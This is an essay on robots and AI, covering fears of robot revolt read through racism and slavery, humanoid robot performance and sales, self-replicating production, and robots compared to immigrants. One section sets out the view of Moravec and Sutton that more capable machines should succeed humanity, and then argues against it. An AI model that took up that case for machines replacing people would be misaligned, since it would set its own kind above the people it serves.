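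The players in the shooting game were reacting to a possible attacker, and the commenters were mostly contemptuous. Neither group feared that the robot was better than they were. If Cave and Dihal are right about films, racism has influenced ideas about robots in two conflicting ways. People are quicker to see a Black robot as a physical threat, but they picture the robot that might surpass them as white.

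### The slave who rebels

Dihal also writes about robot uprisings as slave revolts in *Enslaved Minds* (2020). She observes that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it relied on the labour of an exploited underclass. Using a machine for its strength raises no moral problem, but using one that has a mind might. She argues that if intelligent machines are slaves, they could be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. She uses *R.U.R.*, *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels as examples.

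The idea isn't confined to critics of fiction. Loh and Loh, in *Robots and Their Tasks in Society*, say that the vision of the robot as an artificial slave guided the development of robotics itself. Today's advertisements for household robots offer a politer form of the life that Domin planned for mankind in *R.U.R.*

Despina Kakoudaki, a literature professor, counts robot slavery among four themes in stories about artificial people. According to American University's *We, Robot* (2014), she traces such stories to ancient creation myths and warns against treating each one as merely a product of its time. In *Unmaking People* (2018), she points out that artificial people are created as adults. Nobody owes them the protection that children get, so their makers can put them to work or send them to war immediately.

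Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is Kakoudaki's main example, and it already puts the fear in terms of race. Victor Frankenstein refuses his creature a mate because their descendants might be "a race of devils" who would threaten the human race. The creature, however, says he was good until people drove him away and would be good again if they made him happy. Kakoudaki wants readers to ask why Victor rejects him. If Victor rejects him because of how he was made, he is thinking like racists who explain a person's exclusion by his body. But by the time Victor talks about devils, he has a better reason, because the creature has murdered his brother.

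Slaveholders felt the same mixture of guilt and fear. Jefferson wrote in 1820 that slaveholders had a wolf by the ear and could "neither hold him, nor safely let him go". They feared the people they enslaved, who had every reason to hate them. Read this way, a story about a robot revolt is partly about a master who expects the punishment he deserves.

Comparing robots to slaves works only if an owner can wrong the machine. Enslaved people had lives and purposes of their own before anyone captured them, and their owners knew it. An owner can't wrong a dishwasher, though whether one could wrong some future machine is a serious question. The work of current robots could count as slavery only if they were able to suffer or care about their freedom, and nobody has shown that they are. The comparison also fits poorly when rulers use machines to control people, because police robots that clear a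 square for a governor are much more like overseers than slaves.

### Should people welcome their successors?

Some people in robotics and AI hope for roughly what these stories warn against. They hold the succession view, that more capable machines will, or should, take humanity's place. Butler wrote half-jokingly of "successors" in 1863, but Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was serious. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots would match human intelligence within fifty years and then carry human culture forward without human bodies. He described them as humanity's children, and in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected the robots to provide people with a comfortable retirement.

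Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, makes a similar case. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity and can decide what happens, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

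Even if every step is right, this is an argument about what *will* happen. Sutton's encouragement to feel good about it needs something more. Everybody dies in the end, but no court accepts that as a defence to murder. To get from "more capable" to "ought to inherit", a supporter of succession needs something like these premises:

1. Machines will become more capable than people.
2. More capable beings are more valuable, or would lead more valuable lives.
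3. The future should belong to the most valuable beings, even at the expense of those already here.
4. So people should let machines take their place.

The first premise is easier to challenge by asking what "capable" covers than by expecting AI to stall, which has become risky. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests don't measure wisdom, altruism or many other things people value. A machine might be better than any human at mathematics and engineering yet have no kindness.

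The second premise is harder to defend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future full of economic and technical marvels in which no one is conscious, and called it a Disneyland without children. Such machines could do everything better than people and still have lives worth nothing, because they wouldn't be conscious. A supporter of succession could reply that future machines will be conscious. Perhaps they will, but that is a separate claim, which no test of capability can establish.

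Even a machine with a rich inner life would not automatically have a claim to other people's future. Jefferson's remark about Newton applies here too. Moravec's comparison with children supports such a claim less than it seems to. Parents leave the farm to their own children because they love them, and very few would leave it to the most gifted child in the county. Children also don't usually inherit the farm while their parents still live there and want to stay.

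In his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent aliens who understand human affairs better than people do and conclude that the world would be better without them. Williams thought a person could quite reasonably answer, "Which side are you on?" In his view, people can be loyal to humanity without proving that humans are the best beings. A defender of letting machines succeed humans will say that people have used the same kind of loyalty to excuse racism.

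In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, accused Elon Musk at a party of being a speciesist, someone who treats a form of life as inferior just because it is made of silicon rather than carbon. On this view, the people who refuse to share power with machines are the ones acting like a master race. The accusation would be fair if machines had feelings and interests like those of people and Musk ignored them because of what the machines were made of. Racism was wrong partly because the people it excluded could suffer and hope as much as anyone else. They did not have to be better than their rulers at anything to deserve equal treatment, and being better does not give machines a claim to rule either.

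Both the succession view and the doctrine of a master race treat superiority as grounds for a right to take over. They otherwise differ greatly, since neither Moravec nor Sutton wants anyone to conquer or kill people, and they don't belong to the group they put first. But someone who believes that the best should inherit the world will struggle to explain what is wrong with a takeover by machines that are good enough.

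### What the experiments measure

Psychologists study how people feel about robots, usually by showing volunteers a picture or a video and asking whether they agree with statements about the harm that robots might do. Researchers often separate two kinds of perceived threat, a distinction borrowed from work on prejudice between human groups. A *realistic threat* is to jobs, safety or resources, and an *identity threat* is to the belief that humans are special.

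Ferrari and colleagues ran two studies using pictures of machine-like robots, humanoid robots, and androids that looked almost exactly like people. Participants thought the androids could do humanity the most damage, followed by the humanoids and then the machine-like robots. In the second study, they also judged that androids blurred the line between people and robots the most, which accounted for much of their concern. IEEE Spectrum reported the work under a headline about nobody wanting social robots that look like humans. The headline overstates the finding, because participants judged what the robots might do to humanity as a whole rather than rejecting one for their own use.

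*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone, 2016) comes closest to testing the fear of a master race, because its experiment combined human likeness with superior ability. Participants watched a video of either an android or a more mechanical-looking humanoid, and some also learned that new robots could outperform people at various physical and mental tasks. Among those people, the android made robots seem significantly more threatening than the humanoid did, and it reduced support for robotics research. Among participants who heard nothing about ability, perceived threat did not differ significantly between the two robots.

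So a human face seems to matter most on a machine that is also better than people. The difference may still be small, however, because "significant" means only that chance would rarely produce it. The finding is good news for the companies now selling humanoids, because most of their robots look like machines. Tesla's Optimus, for example, has a blank dark panel instead of a face.

Control also affects how threatening robots seem. In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck found that participants felt more threatened by robots described as autonomous, and so able to disregard human orders, than by robots that were not. They saw the autonomous robots as a greater threat both to human safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness. This response is sensible in the port example, where the danger comes from a system that its managers can't correct. It is much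 less sensible in the example of the governor's square, where people would be safer if the police robots could disregard an order to attack them. Participants in an experiment of this kind would probably still rate the obedient robots as less threatening.

None of these experiments can show whether robots are dangerous. The participants were reacting to what researchers told them about machines in a video. They had not worked beside a robot, competed with one for a job or tried to switch one off. In 2016, volunteers still largely had to take it on trust that a robot could beat people at a range of mental tasks, and they may feel differently now that they use such software every week. The method is also better suited to studying dangers that look alarming on screen. The port's control software has no face, and a video of it at work would show only cranes moving containers.

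Surveys of the general public show a calmer attitude. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey of the European Union, 61 per cent of respondents had a positive view of robots and AI, yet 72 per cent agreed that these technologies steal people's jobs. Many respondents must have held both opinions. They apparently liked the machines overall but worried about losing work to them, which is closer to a fear of displacement than of domination.

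### Do robots turn people against one another?

If people see robots as a rival group, the arrival of robots might also change how people treat one another. Two sets of studies from 2020 point in opposite directions. In the first, *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who worried more about automation tended to be more hostile to immigration. This correlation has several possible explanations. Someone who is afraid of losing a job may resent every competitor, and it is easier to blame a neighbour than software. Or the same people may dislike change of any kind.

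Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray expected that robots could make people less prejudiced, because differences of race and religion might seem small beside the difference between a human and a machine. They reported six studies with a total of 3,312 participants in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* In the first, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outsiders. In the later studies, which were experiments, participants reminded of the growing robot workforce expressed less prejudice, were more willing to accept outsiders as leaders or relatives, and divided pay more equally in an economic simulation. A stronger sense of belonging to one human group seemed to explain the change.

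Both findings can be true, because the effect may depend on how people think about robots. People who see robots as strange new beings have a reason to feel closer to other humans, but people who are worried about paying the rent may not. Reading about robots for a few minutes is also very different from losing a job to one, and people give up little by being generous in a simulation.

Jackson and colleagues' participants imagined a robot workforce that was foreign to everybody. Real robots come from particular companies in particular countries, and governments may encourage people to think of them as "ours" and "theirs". Čapek's Domin planned to do that with his National Robots. People who learn to fear another country's robots could easily come to think less of the people who built them.

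## Are humanoid robots overtaking people?

Anyone can now check whether robots outrun people, because the races are public. The results are less useful for judging whether a robot could take a cannery job, which requires hands that keep working all day.

### Running and balance

On 19 April 2026, Lightning, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished the robots' half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The men's world record is 57:20, set by the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo in Lisbon the month before, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). Lightning also beat the 56:42 that Kiplimo ran in Barcelona in 2025, which does not stand as the record. The winning robot in 2025 took 2:40:42.

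Honor's Lightning robot steered itself. A second Honor robot, controlled by a person, finished in 48:19, but the scoring favoured autonomy, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). About 40 per cent of the robots ran autonomously.

*Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the winner crashed into a railing metres from the line and that people had to get it back on its feet. The rules allowed this help, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026), and other robots also fell. A human runner who accepted such help would risk disqualification. But a lead of almost seven minutes is far too large for the help to explain, so the best two-legged robots are faster than people over this distance on a prepared course.

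Humanoid robots are also faster than people over short distances. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. It ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record, and jumped 2.88 metres from a standing start. The times don't show whether a robot steered itself, though that matters less on a straight track than over a half-marathon.

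Cars outran people long ago, so the robots' balance is more impressive than their speed. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) finds that current machines walk reliably on flat ground and increasingly well on rough ground. But they still have little understanding of what they are stepping on. A hiker can spot a loose stone or a branch that will roll, and choose another foothold.

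### Lifting, hands and a full shift

Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, says the production version of its Atlas humanoid, introduced in January 2026, can lift 50 kg, or 30 kg in sustained work. The American workplace guideline starts from a limit of 23 kg in ideal conditions and lowers it for awkward or frequent lifts, so on paper Atlas can already lift more than most employers should ask of a worker. Champion weightlifters can raise more than 260 kg overhead, but few jobs require that. The Atlas figures are the maker's own, and they would be the same whether the robot was autonomous or a person was steering it.

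Four-legged robots can carry up to 180 kg, according to Frey and colleagues. A humanoid must constantly adjust its balance to stay upright, which makes walking and handling objects harder.

Much of the best evidence on dexterity comes from robots that have two arms but no legs. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, tested its robots on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, including unlocking a door with a key, turning a sock the right way out and washing a greasy frying pan. The robots worked autonomously and, by the company's own count, succeeded in about half of their attempts, while most adults would succeed almost every time.

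Makers claim that Unitree's small G1 runs for about two hours on one charge, Atlas for four, and Figure 03, from the Californian start-up Figure, for five. A person can work an eight-hour shift with a meal break. The difference matters less in a factory, where UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. In November 2025, a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot walked 106 kilometres over three days with battery changes, a third of the distance the best human runners have covered in a single day.

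Reliability is harder to judge, because companies usually publish videos of successes. Figure gave a more useful account in November 2025, after its robots had spent months at a BMW plant in South Carolina placing sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. They worked autonomously in ten-hour shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 running hours. Figure aimed to place over 99 per cent of parts correctly, and it reported that the robots' forearms broke most often.

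These robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, so even with a 99 per cent success rate they would misplace about seven parts over ten hours, any of which might stop the line. A factory that has to keep someone nearby to deal with misplaced parts has not saved a whole worker's wages.

### Unfamiliar homes

A factory can arrange everything around a robot, but in a home, objects such as cups are not always in the same place. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a household humanoid from the company 1X. With a 1X employee in a headset steering it, the robot took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, which a person could have done in a few seconds.

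Buyers don't seem to mind. *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026), an essay very critical of humanoids, reports more than 10,000 orders for Neo at $20,000 each.

The best autonomous results again came from a different kind of robot. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a machine with wheels and two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company acknowledged that the robot still made mistakes. Newer models may do better than either of these, but a fair test would have to use a house the robot's makers had never visited and a job they had not chosen.

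### How the robots learn

Robots have improved much faster at walking than at handling things, largely because of how they learn. Developers usually teach a robot to walk in a computer simulation, as Frey and colleagues describe. The program controlling the simulated robot tries movements, receives a score for staying upright and going where it should, and finds movements that score better. Developers vary conditions such as the friction of the ground and the weight of the robot so that the program does not depend on one exact set of physics. After thousands of simulated hours, they copy the program to a real robot, which can often walk without further training.

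This works well because walking mostly involves hard feet pushing on the ground, which a simulator can represent fairly accurately. A wet sponge or a tangled sleeve is much harder to simulate. For tasks involving such objects, developers increasingly use a vision-language-action model, an AI system that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces movements. It is usually built on a model already trained on pictures and text, so it can connect the word "cup" with the cup on the table. Developers then train it on demonstrations, often recordings of what the robot sees and does while a person steers it through the task.

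Demonstrations are slow to collect because each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Robots already at work can also supply data. The Robot Report describes a system from AgiBot that updates such a model across a group of robots while they are in use. If this works well, a robot that learns to open a stiff drawer in one building could pass that skill directly to robots elsewhere, which human apprentices cannot do.

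Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) also describes newer models that choose a movement and predict what will happen next. The firm expects the predictions to help robots with long tasks and unfamiliar settings.

Humanoid robots still have a weak sense of touch. Cameras cannot measure how hard a finger is pressing, and the hand often hides the object it is holding from view. Researchers have built artificial skin that can sense contact, but Frey and colleagues report that it wears out too quickly and is hard to fit into a robot.

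### Brooks's case about touch

Rodney Brooks co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In September 2025 he published the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. It mainly criticized the plan to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people using theirs, an approach he attributed to Tesla and Figure, among others.

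Supporters of that plan point out that AI learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write by training on huge amounts of data. Brooks replied that in each case people had already worked out how to capture the right data. For speech, engineers had spent decades learning which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch, and more videos would not help, because a video of a hand doesn't record the forces on its skin.

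He also noted that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, many of them in the fingertips. In a demonstration from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, the same task took her about four times as long, although she could still see normally.

Some recent results count against him. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for most of a day and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The robots used simple grippers and relied on cameras, with nothing like human skin. A robot can also roughly estimate force from the current its motors draw, which rises with the load. Companies are now adding touch sensing too, and Figure says the fingertips of its 2025 robot can detect a weight of three grams.

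These results weaken the idea that useful handwork needs a human sense of touch. They give less support to the plan Brooks was criticizing, because the espresso-making robots had no fingers and learned mainly from people steering the same robots and from their own practice. Adding touch sensors to fingertips also concedes part of his argument. Still, the woman with numb fingers did eventually light the match. A robot without touch might be slow and clumsy but still worth buying if it was cheap enough and could work all night.

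Brooks also warned about safety, advising people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by about eight, so a full-size humanoid hits the ground, or a child, much harder than a small one does. Frey and colleagues find a large gap between the movements legged robots can make and those engineers can prove safe. For a household robot, safety may matter more than the ability to fold a shirt.

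### Who buys them

Organizations that count humanoid robots disagree about how many there are. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts only autonomous robots for industrial and professional use, but includes ones without legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Others include more kinds of customer. The research firm Omdia first estimated about 13,000 deliveries for 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), and later more than 14,500, according to The Week's *China and the rise of the humanoid robots*. CGTN (2026) reported the highest count for that year, from another research firm, IDC.

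IDC reported that humanoid robot shipments grew 432% in the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*), while Smart Analytics Global reported 272% growth (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*).

| Who counted | Where it appeared | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
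| IFR | The Straits Times | About 7,000 | – | – |
| Omdia | TechNode, The Week | About 13,000, later over 14,500 | – | – |
| IDC | CGTN, Koetsier | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | Counterpoint Research | About 16,000, from its growth rate | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | TechRepublic | – | About 19,100 | Nearly 60,000 |

The counts also differ for individual companies. Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids in 2025, while the company claimed more than 5,500, a figure that Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) repeats. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 1,100 robots from the Chinese maker Galbot, and IDC counted about 400, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış*. But every firm finds very rapid growth, and all three counts for 2026 put AgiBot first and Unitree second. By IDC's count, Chinese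 companies made at least 95 per cent of the robots. Figure, the only American company in IDC's top ten, shipped tens of robots.

IDC's average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Unitree's basic G1 costs $13,500, less than many small cars.

Most of the customers are Chinese as well, and the Chinese state was the largest single buyer in 2025. Local governments have set up centres where robots practise tasks and produce training data, so some of the demand comes from trying to make robots useful rather than from already having a use for them. IDC finds that about 69 per cent of the robots from early 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier, so buyers are starting to use more of them for other work.

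By Counterpoint's figures, manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics for 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. UBTECH alone delivered over 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and Shenzhen Government Online describes them working in car, logistics and chip plants. But Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

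Other kinds of robot are far more common. IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) counts more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025 and five million in use. Most cannot walk, and people don't see them as a rival race, but they have been doing factory jobs for decades.

### Tesla's production lines

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making Optimus on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) quotes the company calling these robots its first "production-quality bots". Tesla did not say how many it had made, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, a French guide that follows the company's documents, found no price either.

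Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, and Musk wants 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Tesla is also building a second plant in Texas, with a planned capacity of ten million a year. iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* points out that these are planned capacities, not robots Tesla has built. Musk expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers near the end of 2027. Nearly everything he announced at the December meeting was also a target, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

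Musk's earlier targets are a reason for caution. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would probably make several thousand Optimus robots that year, but the company did not announce the start of production until 21 months later.

Tesla's Optimus robot is unfinished in the ways Brooks would expect. Tesla's managers say that the hand is still the hardest component. Musk has said that other parts need work to keep the robot from wearing out quickly, and that it is not yet ready for open-ended tasks. Demonstrations have not settled how much it can do on its own. In December 2025 an Optimus fell over backwards at an event in Miami, and *Tesla Aktie*, a German article for investors, reports that the robot's hand movements during the fall started an argument about whether someone was controlling it.

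At the December 2026 meeting, Musk guessed that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue, according to MarketBeat. He also said that mass-producing it is substantially harder than building prototypes. Chinese companies have already begun to learn how to mass-produce robots by selling simpler ones.

### A billion robots by 2050

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects about a billion humanoids by 2050. Starting from Omdia's 14,500 in 2025, deliveries would have to grow by about 50 per cent every year for 25 years. If no robot is ever retired, the total is:

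14,500 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5²⁵) ≈ 1.1 billion

A rate of just over 49 per cent would give almost exactly a billion. The table shows the resulting figures for individual years alongside some published forecasts. The 2035 forecast is Omdia's, from the Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

| Year | Deliveries that year at 50 per cent growth | Forecasts of deliveries |
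|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22,000 | Over 50,000 (Counterpoint); 90,000 (Bank of America) |
| 2030 | 110,000 | Over 750,000 (IDC); 1.2 million (Bank of America) |
| 2035 | 840,000 | 2.6 million (Omdia) |
| 2040 | 6.3 million | – |
| 2050 | 366 million | – |

If 50,000 robots are delivered in 2026, the growth needed afterwards falls to about 44 per cent a year, which looks easy in the early years. But a third of the billion robots would have to come in the final year, when factories would be making about four times as many humanoids as the world's current annual output of cars and trucks. Current sales figures don't show that anyone could make that many robots or find enough buyers for them.

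Most of the robots would be new in 2050, so retiring old ones would lower the number in use by only about 4 per cent if each lasted eight years, and by about 30 per cent if each lasted three.

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about the near future. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 deliveries in 2030. The industry passed 10,000 two years early and will probably pass 38,000 four years early. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted 510,000 for 2030, and IDC raised that figure by nearly half within months. Forecasts for 2050 could still be much too high, because selling robots to laboratories and dance troupes is little evidence of whether hundreds of millions of households will want one.

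### Robots that build robots

Ordinary products don't help to make more of themselves. A useful robot could. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, set out this possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical production to speed up in three stages, once AI can do the thinking involved in design and management:

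1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and fully automated factories build more robots and more factories. With current physical technology, the whole system might double about once a year.
3. Very small machines build things at the scale of molecules and copy themselves within days or weeks.

The second stage concerns humanoids, though the factories could use robots of any shape. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become a billion in about ten years. If it grew by 50 per cent a year, that would take about 17 years.

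How fast robots could multiply depends on the total work needed to make each one. As an invented example, suppose that final assembly takes 50 hours per robot, and that mining the metals, making the chips, generating the power and building the factories takes another 4,950. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year could then do enough work to produce one more robot a year, but counting only assembly would give a hundred. A video of robots on a robot assembly line is therefore weak evidence of how fast they could multiply.

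Robots also have to be able to do nearly all of that work. If people still had to do 5 per cent of it, output could grow to about twenty times what those people could produce alone, but adding more robots would not raise it further. Robots' clumsy hands are therefore a problem for the whole argument, and so are jobs that the law requires a person to do. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to help build robots for decades, yet the world's stock of industrial robots grew by only 9 per cent in 2025. Hadshar and Davidson could fairly reply that people were still doing most of the other work, which they expect to change.

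Magnets would limit robot production more than steel would. A billion robots weighing 60 kg each would contain 60 million tonnes of material, while the world makes almost two billion tonnes of steel every year. But if each robot needed 2 kg of strong rare-earth magnets for its motors, the robots delivered in 2050 would use over 700,000 tonnes of them, well above current world production. Engineers might find substitutes, but new mines and refineries usually take years to open.

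Electricity supply would not prevent the number of humanoid robots from reaching one billion. If each used 500 watts around the clock, a billion robots would need about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates. After three more doublings, which would take three years under the one-year assumption, they would need slightly more than all of it, and generation would then have to grow as quickly as the number of robots.

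Factories also take time to build. A chip plant can take three years, so a plant started this year cannot supply chips for this year's robots. Companies could start earlier, but they would have to spend huge sums before knowing whether the robots would sell. Robots might also build the plants faster. The one-year doubling could result from automating nearly everything, but as of late 2026 nobody had done that in even one supply chain.

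### Three meanings of "outpace"

Humanoid robots have outperformed people at running, and perhaps at lifting boxes for long periods, but they had not done so at ordinary handwork in the results described here. Their abilities don't all improve together, so a robot that beats an Olympic sprinter may still be worse than an ordinary person at emptying a dishwasher.

A robot that works more slowly than a person can still be cheap per hour. A $29,600 robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years costs about $2.50 an hour to buy. If power and repairs add a dollar an hour, and a technician paid $40 an hour looks after four robots, the total is about $13.50 an hour. At half a person's speed, the robot would do an hour's worth of human work for about $27. If it reaches full speed and the technician can look after twenty robots, that cost falls to about $5.50 with no change in the robot's price.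 A robot that needs constant steering saves much less, since its owner must pay for both the machine and the person steering it.

Humanoids are furthest from overtaking people in numbers. In late 2026, there was roughly one humanoid for every 100,000 people. Even a billion humanoids in 2050 would be about one for every ten people. Shah reports a mathematical model in which self-reproducing robots outnumber people by 2083, but no humanoid can yet build another, and numbers give a group no power unless its members can act together. Five million industrial robots have changed how many workers factories hire without needing to outnumber them.

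## Are robots like immigrants?

Immigrants, like robots, can affect hiring in an industry without outnumbering its workers. In January 2026, two well-known speakers compared robots and AI to immigrants within two weeks of each other, one to welcome the technology and the other to warn against it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the CES technology show in Las Vegas that factories need "AI immigrants" to "do the type of work that maybe we decided not to do anymore", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* (2026). He put the shortage of workers at tens of millions and blamed ageing populations, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He also said that robots would create jobs, because a growing economy hires more people. Nvidia sells chips and software for robots, so it would profit from their wider use.

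On 20 January the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be "millions of AIs". He said people who worry about human immigrants usually fear that they will take jobs, change the local culture or be politically disloyal. He wasn't sure that this was true of all human immigrants, but "it will definitely be true of the AI immigrants", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

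Huang meant physical robots, while Harari mostly meant software, which he said could travel at the speed of light without a visa. An imported humanoid robot has to go through customs, although its maker can later update its software from anywhere.

Harari repeated the warning in the Czech Republic later that year, this time conceding more to people who oppose immigration. Newstream's *Profesor Harari* reports that he called their worries "rational" but added that they don't apply to every migrant and that AI immigrants deserve far more attention. He also told the Czech news channel ČT24 that AI migrants are much more dangerous than human ones and really do take people's jobs.

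Both versions are unfair to immigrants. A Tom's Hardware reporter who was in the room with Huang wrote that many people would find it an oversimplification to say that immigrants do the jobs others don't want. Most people will do unpleasant work if it pays enough, so the work "we decided not to do" may be work that employers decided not to pay enough for. Harari doubts the accusations against human immigrants, but his warning is most persuasive to listeners who already find those accusations frightening.

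### Robots as extra workers

In *From Immigrants to Robots*, the American economists Borjas and Freeman (2019) measured how robots and immigrants affect jobs, treating both as a labour supply shock, a sudden rise in the labour available in a market. They combined 19.5 million survey observations of individual American workers from 2004 to 2016 with the number of industrial robots that manufacturers had shipped to each industry.

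Comparing industries directly would be misleading. High wages encourage employers to buy robots and also attract immigrants, so industries with more robots could pay well even if the robots were pushing pay down. Borjas and Freeman therefore used instrumental variables, which predict how many robots or immigrants an industry gets but should not otherwise affect its wages. For robots, they used shipments to the same industry in Japan and Germany, which should reflect better technology rather than conditions in America. For immigrants, they used the places and industries where people from each country worked in 1970. Both methods have weaknesses, since a worldwide slump in car sales would affect all three countries, and whatever drew immigrants to a place in 1970 may still affect its wages.

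Borjas and Freeman found that adding one robot for every hundred workers lowered hourly pay in an industry by about 1.2 per cent, roughly three times the effect of the same increase in immigrants. Employment fell by about 2.5 workers for each robot. They concluded that one industrial robot reduces pay and employment about as much as two or three extra workers do. People without a university degree bore the losses, while graduates' pay rose, probably because robots require engineers.

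Their model works like any market in which supply rises. Pay falls until employers want to hire the extra labour:

wage change = −(γ × ΔR / L) / (s + d)

ΔR is the number of new robots, L is the number of existing workers, and γ (gamma) is the labour one robot supplies, measured in workers. If wages fall by 1 per cent, existing workers offer s per cent less labour and employers want d per cent more, so each 1 per cent fall absorbs s + d per cent of extra labour. Employment of existing workers changes by s times the wage change. For immigrants, the formula uses ΔM, the number of immigrants, and θ (theta), the labour one immigrant supplies compared with an existing worker.

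As an example, suppose that an industry has 100,000 workers and that s and d are both 0.5.

| | 1,000 robots, γ = 2.5 | 1,000 immigrants, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labour on offer | 2.5% | 1% |
| Change in pay | −2.5% | −1% |
| Change in employment of existing workers | −1.25%, or 1,250 people | −0.5%, or 500 people |
| Change in the total number of people employed | 1,250 fewer | 500 more |

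The values of s and d are only illustrative. Borjas and Freeman found that employment fell about twice as much as pay in percentage terms, which implies an s of about 2. That is plausible for a single industry, because a welder who leaves car-making can look for work in shipbuilding. With s at 2 and d still at 0.5, the thousand robots would lower pay by only 1 per cent, but 2,000 people would leave the industry. Many of them might find work elsewhere, but Borjas and Freeman didn't track workers who left an industry.

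It also leaves out any jobs created in making robots, or when cars become cheaper and people spend the savings on something else. Almost all the robots were mechanical arms in factories, about half of them at carmakers. The data include no humanoids or office software, so they can't show whether AI will replace bankers, journalists and lawyers, as Harari expects. Borjas and Freeman thought robots had been too few to disrupt the American labour market as a whole. Employers were buying tens of thousands of robots a year, while hundreds of thousands of immigrant workers were arriving.

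Nobody has measured γ for a humanoid. A humanoid that worked at half a person's speed but for twice a full-time worker's hours, or 4,000 hours a year, would have a γ of about 1 and so count as one immigrant. If all the roughly 50,000 humanoids likely to be delivered in 2026 went to the United States and worked that well, they would add about 0.03 per cent to its labour supply.

### Later estimates

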